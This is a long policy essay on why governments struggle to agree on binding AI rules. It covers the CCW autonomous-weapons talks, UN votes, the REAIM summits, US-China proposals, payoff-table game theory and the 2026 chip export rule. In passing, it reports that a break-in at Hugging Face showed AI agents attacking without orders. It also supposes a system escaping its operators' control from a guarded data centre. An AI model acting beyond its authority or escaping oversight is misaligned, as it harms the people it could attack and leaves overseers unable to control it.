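The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. It has a small support staff but no inspectors. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

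The experts adopted the text by consensus on 4 September 2026, narrowly meeting their deadline after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock on the last evening so that delegates could finish it.

The talks' most useful achievement was a common description of the weapons. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) described them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. On the last day, the chair explained that the description depends on a system's capability, not the purpose it was designed for. A government therefore can't exempt a weapon by calling it defensive.

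The chair also said that an attack on a particular enemy formation identified by military staff falls under a special provision for specific groups of targets. If the staff name only a class of objects and the weapon decides which ones to hit, the weapon meets the description of an autonomous weapon. Country B's government could therefore no longer deny that its drones are autonomous weapons, though it could still argue that its officer was exercising enough control.

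The text lost some of its content so that delegations could reach consensus. The chair removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the alternative, "should", might have weakened duties that states already have, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final week. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

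The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted two more rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the targets of others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that troops borrow for a day. A weapon programmed to attack the bus might strike after the troops have left and the ordinary passengers have returned.

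Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. It argues that existing law already covers them and that they could reduce the harm of war. The second claim may be true for some attacks on ships and vehicles, because a machine doesn't panic or seek revenge. It is much weaker for attacks on people. Soldiers must not kill an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon would not risk doing so.

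Even an ambitious treaty on this basis would leave out two of the three military uses. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so it does not govern nuclear command. A program like Lavender would also fall outside the description as long as a person orders each strike, even if that person takes only 20 seconds to decide.

### The review conference and the consensus rule

By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules to the CCW's review conference in November, but their proposal failed. The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The experts will recommend its legal form,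 according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Three states could prevail over nearly 100 because CCW members decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal by objecting. A single opponent can also offer its agreement in exchange for weaker wording, which the others usually accept because the alternative is no decision.

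The rule also applies to procedure, so a state can delay a meeting before anyone discusses weapons. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation. Delegates had to hold the whole annual meeting informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Russian objections also forced the cancellation of several formal sessions at the 2026 review conference.

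India and South Korea want to keep the talks in the CCW, which works by consensus, because the major military powers belong to it. South Africa, which favours a treaty, also warned against moving elsewhere. Supporters of the 1997 landmine ban negotiated their treaty outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Moving the talks on autonomous weapons would probably produce stronger rules sooner, but those rules would not bind the countries that build many of the most advanced of these weapons.

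The November result is slightly better than another round of discussion because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty remained possible. But the same states can block it in 2028, and the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, conceded that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

### UN votes and military AI summits

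The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a minority of states cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. The votes are useful mainly as a record of where governments stand. The 2023 row below comes from United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and the 2024 totals from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The 2025 totals come from the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and from United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

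| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024, full Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025, full Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia and the United States, among others |
| 2025, full Assembly | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
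| 2025, full Assembly | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution on autonomous weapons in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has barely changed in three years, but the United States has become more opposed. It neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained, but it voted against all three resolutions in 2025.

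The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted no, although they had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. They probably objected to the Assembly setting terms for their nuclear forces and to language anticipating the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The resolution is also much broader than the Biden-Xi statement, because it covers warning and communications systems as well as the decision to fire.

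A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) seeks voluntary principles, which should be easier to accept. More than 50 countries endorsed the outcome of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed that of the second, in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number of signatories later rose to 45, according to the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry.

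The United States and China both declined to sign, the first time that neither had endorsed a REAIM outcome. Russia and India are not on the Spanish list either. Some delegates blamed the general reluctance on tension between Washington and its European allies. Dawn reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Ukraine signed while fighting a war in which it relies heavily on drones, so fear of an adversary can't explain every refusal. The principles are also mild enough that Turkey endorsed them while opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons.

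### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests much narrower rules for the United States and China. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote it after taking part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in 2019. The dialogue had already produced parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms, because each team needed to know precisely what the other meant, according to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

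Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The definition would stop the two governments from using the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

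The hotline is meant for a fast-moving cyber exchange in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. The first country could call before anyone retaliates to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The United States and China already have a military crisis hotline, but its record is discouraging. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon, which the United States shot down that month. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questioned the hotline's usefulness in January 2026, The Straits Times reports. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI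 incidents in September, but it could have the same problem unless Beijing authorises junior officers to pass on basic facts without waiting for the leadership.

The red lines are also hard to verify. A country that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network can't tell from the intruder's code whether a person ordered the operation. The attacker could claim that a human had approved it, which would satisfy Sisson's rule, but the intrusion would still look like the start of a war. Banning all intrusions into nuclear command systems would be clearer than banning only autonomous ones, but intelligence services would resist it because they want to know what those systems are doing.

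Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared. Trump had warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. But Sisson's and Jiang's limits are narrow and would hardly slow either country's AI industry. Their main benefit might be within each military, where a clear order that no program may attack nuclear command systems by itself would affect how engineers design software and what officers are allowed to switch on. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to put at least that ban in writing.

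## Why agreement on a danger does not lead to an agreement to act

In biology, cyberspace and war, governments describe the dangers of AI in similar words but do not agree to binding rules. Each field has its own difficulties, such as the consensus rule in weapons talks, but in all three a government can sincerely fear an outcome and still gain, in the short run, from actions that make it more likely. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when a shared fear overcomes that temptation.

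### Two games with the same danger

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to restrain their most advanced AI development or to race. Both agree that a race is dangerous. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second, and higher numbers are better. In a coordination game, a country gains little by racing alone, perhaps because any disaster would hit it too:

| Coordination game | B restrains | B races |
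|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to show restraint, A does best by doing the same, because 3 is more than 2. If A expects B to race, A will race too. With these numbers, A should show restraint whenever it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so. A joint statement or a hotline can therefore help by raising each side's confidence that the other will show restraint. Once both do, neither has a reason to stop.

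In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays much better. The only change in the next table is that the lone racer gets 5 instead of 2:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each and could honestly say so at a summit.

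Which game governments are in depends partly on the danger. No country gains much from letting terrorists order dangerous DNA, so biological terrorism is close to a coordination game. Offensive hacking is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because intelligence services benefit from it every day. For loss of control, the game depends on what leaders believe. If they think an uncontrollable system would ruin the winner as well, the payoff from racing alone looks like a 2. If they trust their engineers to keep control, it looks like a 5 or much more. Trump seems to hold the latter view. He told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

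### Slow detection and large prizes

Governments deal with one another year after year, so a country that cheats today can expect its rivals to respond later. That can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let T (for temptation) be the payoff for racing alone, R the payoff for mutual restraint, and P the payoff for mutual racing. Suppose a country that cheats collects T for k rounds before the other side notices, and then both race forever. Each country values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

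A country that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, worth R/(1−δ) in total. A cheat gets a total worth [T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1−δ). Keeping the agreement pays when R is at least T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to:

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With R = 3 and P = 1, as in the table for the prisoner's dilemma, the condition gives these results:

| Payoff for racing alone (T) | Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
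|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.96 |

If a round lasts a year and cheating is detected within one round, the agreement survives even when leaders care only half as much about next year as about this one. If detection takes three years, they must care at least 79% as much about next year. A prize of 20 has a larger effect than the slower detection, and with both, almost any impatience breaks the agreement.

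The numbers are invented, but the direction of the results doesn't depend on them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon derives an equivalent condition for continuous time, using the discount rate and the delay before detection in place of δ and k.

AI seems to make agreement difficult because governments have few tested ways to detect a secret training run and the prize for winning may seem enormous. A belief in decisive victory raises T, the payoff from breaking an agreement while the rival keeps it. It also lowers δ, the weight a country gives to future rounds, because a country that expects to win permanently doesn't expect a later round in which its rival could punish it. If leaders came to think that an AI lead was temporary, as the short gaps between American and Chinese models suggest, agreement would become easier even without better inspection.

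Fearon also shows that lopsided agreements are harder to keep, because the country that gets less has more reason to cheat. Suppose a freeze on computing power gave the United States a payoff of 4 and China 2, because the United States already has five times as much computing power. With T = 5 and detection after one round, the United States would keep the deal at any δ above 0.25, but China would need at least 0.75, so the deal could fail even if the United States wanted to keep it.

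### What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

The tables assume that both countries know how much racing is too much, but nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people could lose control of it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied this kind of ignorance in a climate change experiment in which groups had to contribute to a common effort to avoid a catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not affect cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold for triggering it was uncertain.

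In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine collective action. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Before buying chips, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges to contribute. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only the range from which a computer would draw it after they had paid.

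| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups of ten that avoided catastrophe for certain | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 out of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 out of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | None | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | None | 18% |

The collapse between the second and third rows follows from arithmetic. An expensive chip costs a student 95 cents after the 5 cents returned. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip cuts the risk by 5 points, which is worth only 75 cents, so a selfish student keeps the money. Buying the chip stops being worthwhile for that student once the range exceeds about 15.8 chips.

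Everyone in these groups knew they faced the same loss, so they agreed about the danger more completely than governments ever will, but that wasn't enough. Almost everyone honoured their pledges when the threshold was known, but fewer than one student in five did when the range was widest. A summit declaration about a danger with an unknown threshold may therefore be sincere and still be a poor guide to what its signatories will do.

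Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning partway through a game could rescue cooperation. The 240 participants played in groups of six, and each could put part of a $40 stake into a common fund over ten rounds. Some groups knew that the fund needed $120, while others knew only that it needed somewhere between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the groups without an exact figure unexpectedly received a narrower range.

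If the threshold had turned out to be $120, 90% of the fully informed groups would have avoided the loss, compared with 30% of the groups that received no warning. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 raised the share only to 40%. One that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised the share to 70%, but each condition had only ten groups, so the improvement over no warning could be due to chance.

These experiments apply to AI only in part. They fit loss of control best, because biological and cyber threats have no single threshold and probably grow with each more capable model. Even for loss of control, AI may be a harder case than the laboratory. The students knew that a threshold existed, whereas some AI researchers doubt that there is one. The experiments also didn't reward anyone for getting closest to the threshold, which is roughly what AI companies compete to do. Finally, the students'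 contributions were added together, so one member could make up for another who gave too little, but a single AI developer might cross the threshold for everyone.

Other differences are more encouraging. The experiments used ten anonymous students, whereas the main players in AI are two governments that know each other and can retaliate. The feared loss is also far greater than €15. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss, so a government that took extinction seriously might hold back even with only a vague idea of where the danger lay. The experiments didn't test losses near that size, but they do suggest that research to locate the danger more precisely has diplomatic value, and that a general warning has much less. The break-in at Hugging Face was a general warning, because it showed that agents could attack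 without orders but not how much more capable they would have to be before nobody could stop them.

### Bargaining over terms that may last

Two governments have to agree on terms before they can comply with them. Suppose Washington wants to freeze each country's computing power at its present level and Beijing wants equal limits for both. Each would prefer either deal to an unlimited race, so a deal should be possible, but each has a reason to wait for the other to give in.

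Fearon's main point is that this waiting gets worse the longer states expect the terms to last. In his model, if neither side concedes at once, the average delay is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the annual values that one country puts on its preferred deal and on its rival's, c₁ and c₂ are what each country loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. Fearon works an example with x = 1, y = 0 and annual losses of 5 each. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the average delay is one year, and the two sides agree within the first year about 63% of the time. If they are more patient, with a discount rate of 2%, the average delay rises to five years and the chance of agreement in the first year drops to about 18%.

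Patience therefore makes a deal easier to keep, as the condition for repeated play shows, but harder to reach. Governments would have reason to hold out for years over a limit on AI that might fix the balance of power for decades. Fearon's example describes the slowest outcome in his model, and he accepts that compromise offers could shorten the wait. An AI treaty would leave plenty of room for compromise on thresholds, exemptions and dates. But each government would be unsure how badly the other needed a deal, and could hold out to appear not to need one itself.

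Fearon also predicts that when states don't think anyone could enforce an agreement, they sign vague commitments, discuss how monitoring might one day work, or don't negotiate at all. This fairly describes AI diplomacy since the Bletchley Declaration. It suggests that Washington and Beijing have hardly begun to bargain over limits, and that better inspection would not end their difficulties, because a deal that looked enforceable would give them a reason to bargain hard over its terms.

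One way around this is to make a short-term agreement. The United States and China reached a one-year trade and technology truce in late 2025 (Newsmax, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade*, 2025) and have since extended it to 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). This fits Fearon's argument, though tariffs are easy to restore and a lost lead in AI may not be easy to regain. An AI agreement that expired after two years would give each side less reason to hold out for perfect terms, but also less reason to comply as the end approached.

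### What Washington and Beijing say they want

Trump does not deny the danger. On 19 November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. But he then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything that stifled the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

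It is unclear whether Trump opposed "globalist" or "robust" AI regulation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which relied on the White House press pool, has "robust", while other reports have "globalist". Opposition to globalist regulation would leave room for a strict deal with China alone, but opposition to robust regulation would not.

The United States does make international commitments about AI when they protect its lead. Four days before the speech, it signed a declaration on safeguarding sensitive technologies and supply chains with nine partners, including India, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The obstacle is therefore the country's lead rather than a general dislike of cooperation. In the payoff tables, the leader in a race gives up more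 than anyone else by slowing down, so it wants large concessions in return or an agreement that slows only its rivals.

China talks much more warmly about global governance, but it also refuses to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao wanted rules that make AI systems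 trustworthy without holding back the technology.

Beijing's suspicion has some basis, because Amodei has also called for the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Global Times, the state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". By accepting a pause combined with tighter controls, China would be agreeing to stay behind. It might refuse even if it feared loss of control as much as Amodei does, so its refusal is weak evidence of how seriously it takes the danger.

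The September summit in Washington showed that governments can agree on words more easily than on limits. Besides setting up their channel on AI risks, the two governments agreed, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. They announced no limit on what either country could build.

### The chip rule of 16 November

On the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi again, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a gap in its export controls. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in foreign data centres. The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote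 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries.

The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If those chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate for training, they would perform roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a tenth of the thresholds in South Korea and California. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power at one foreign site to do useful work, but it would struggle to train a frontier model there.

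The rule makes an agreement harder to reach because it offers Washington a substitute, since the United States can try to slow Chinese AI without slowing its own. It also gives Beijing a grievance to settle first. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. China's suspension of its own ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, so each side had a way to hurt the other that was unrelated to AI safety.

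American policy has also changed too often for its promises to be convincing. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for some chips bound for China to case-by-case review. Ten months later the agency tightened the controls. A president who wanted to trade looser controls for Chinese limits on AI might not be able to deliver them. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips. Beijing has reason to question whether any concession would last beyond the next Congress.

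But chip controls can't explain everything. Washington first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration a year later. In 2024, with the chip controls still in force, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. Three days after the November 2026 rule, Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. The controls seem to leave room for modest promises that don't affect the race. They are a far greater obstacle to limits on computing power, because Beijing would have to accept by treaty what it now resists as American policy.

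### Countries that want computing power

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain. According to *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a Geneva Graduate Institute research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, Latin America lacks computing infrastructure and technical expertise and depends on foreign technology firms. A government in that position may see a treaty that limits computing power as a way for rich countries to keep their advantage. The government has little to gain from signing unless the treaty also brings access to chips, models or training.

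China has understood this better than the United States. In 2025 Xi presented the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a way to make AI a "public good for the international community". At the 2026 APEC meeting, he announced $20 million for cooperation among members and for new institutions in fields including digital technology. That sum would not pay for one large data centre, but the offer at least addresses something these governments want.

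The American chip rule has the opposite effect. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. Singapore and the Emirates had signed Washington's declaration on secure supply chains only the day before the department released the rule. Some of these countries earn money by hosting data centres for Chinese customers, so they lose business as well as access to the chips.

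None of them could stop Washington and Beijing from making a deal of their own. They matter more to a universal organisation, where they would have most of the votes, and to the policing of any agreement. Chips in Malaysia, for example, are under Malaysian law. The country's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. A government would probably be more willing to share such records with an international body if it had received something in return.

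### Companies that would slow down if others did

AI companies face the prisoner's dilemma among themselves. Amodei has warned that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead, which he thinks would pose a serious risk to national security. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with his call for a slowdown. Altman also cut back OpenAI's AI development in September and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Such statements are unusual from competitors and weaken the theory that industry simply opposes restraint.

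Even so, the companies' interests diverge over particular rules. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards and tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia earns its money by selling the chips. When the Biden administration announced worldwide chip controls in January 2025, Nvidia called them "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The next administration never enforced the controls, and the November rule formally abolished them.

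A company's promise to slow down is also only as reliable as its belief that others will do the same. Governments could solve that problem by imposing the same rule on every company, as they do with pollution. But each government can bind only the companies within its reach, so states again face the same dilemma. Experts surveyed by Ebner and colleagues ranked companies last among the organisations involved in AI governance, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. That distrust makes it harder for governments to rely on companies' promises in the meantime.

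### The test ban of 1963

Thomas Greminger of GCSP argues that a shared sense of threat can get rivals to negotiate despite these obstacles. He points out in an article for the centre that states with very different views of the world have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation because each had something to gain.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a good check on this argument because fear was at its height and the parties were bitter rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. They could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, because instruments of the time could not always distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. In the following months, Moscow offered two or three inspections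 a year on its territory and Washington lowered its demand to seven, but they never agreed on a number. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow agreed on a narrower treaty in less than two weeks.

The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air from far away, partly by its radioactive debris, so a cheat could not have hidden for long. A cheat would also have gained little, because both sides could go on testing underground. In the repeated game, k was short and T was not much larger than R. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

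Greminger is right that fear can get rivals to negotiate. But after the same crisis, the same leaders managed to ban only the tests they could detect. Fear gave them a reason to finish a deal, though its scope depended on what they could detect and how much they could gain by cheating.

The closest AI counterpart to an open-air nuclear test is probably the publication of a model's weights, which the whole world can see within hours. Washington and Beijing could each promise to stop their companies from publishing models that give substantial help with biological weapons, and each would soon know if the other broke that promise. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can undo a release, and because Chinese companies have won customers around the world with open models. Both governments could still develop such models in private, which makes the promise easier to keep but is also its main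 weakness. Training inside a guarded data centre is the counterpart of an underground test, and a system that escaped its operators' control might well come from there.

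## The forums that exist and what their mandates leave out

If the United States and China agreed to stop their companies from publishing the most dangerous models, they would need a forum where they could settle the wording and later raise complaints. In 2026 governments discussed AI safety at the United Nations, at the G7 summit in Évian, and at meetings in New Delhi, Shanghai, Paris and Barbados. A formal structure would have a mandate over the danger, duties on members, permanent staff and a way to check compliance. None of these forums has all four, and in most cases the founders never intended it to.

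### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their terms. Members adopted it without a vote, according to the General Assembly catalogue.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution requires their annual summary report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which leaves little room for recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, have argued that recommendations would politicise the panel.

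The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alongside another UN conference. Governments and other participants discuss cooperation, and two co-chairs then write a summary. The Assembly gave the meeting no power to adopt rules. It also told the Secretary-General to support both the Dialogue and the panel from existing resources, so four existing offices, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, share the Dialogue's secretariat work, according to the United Nations (2026). The Assembly encouraged companies to contribute voluntarily, as long as the contributions are public, which is awkward because the panel assesses some of the donors' products.

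Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and negotiators tightened this limit during the drafting. In one draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised the two bodies. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself. The July 2025 draft extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the Assembly kept that wording. Under the earlier text, the panel might have argued that it could study a civilian model that an army had adopted, but that would be much harder to argue now.

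The first session of the Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, took no binding decisions. Delegates heard the panel's preliminary report and discussed AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety and human rights. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, a research institute. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

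The consultations before the session drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the Dialogue will grow into a safety body, because only governments can vote on its future.

The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

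### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits started with a much narrower purpose. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government wanted to discuss extreme risks from frontier models, and both the United States and China signed the declaration. The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept that focus, and more AI companies presented frameworks for managing the risks of their models, but China did not sign the ministers' statement.

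France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that participants had to hold their own sessions on security threats in hotels around the city. The organisers put the discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room.

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused. Britain wanted more practical detail on global governance and more on national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States had reportedly already insisted that the text leave out existential risk,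 AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

The fourth summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, focused mostly on access and economic benefits. Dozens of countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which contained only voluntary initiatives. The two leading powers had accepted no duties at Bletchley either, though the language about danger there was much franker.

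The agenda could change this much because each host sets it, and no permanent staff remind the next host what governments promised at the last summit. This informality also let Britain arrange the first summit within months.

### The network of testing institutes

The summits left behind a network of government institutes that test AI models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

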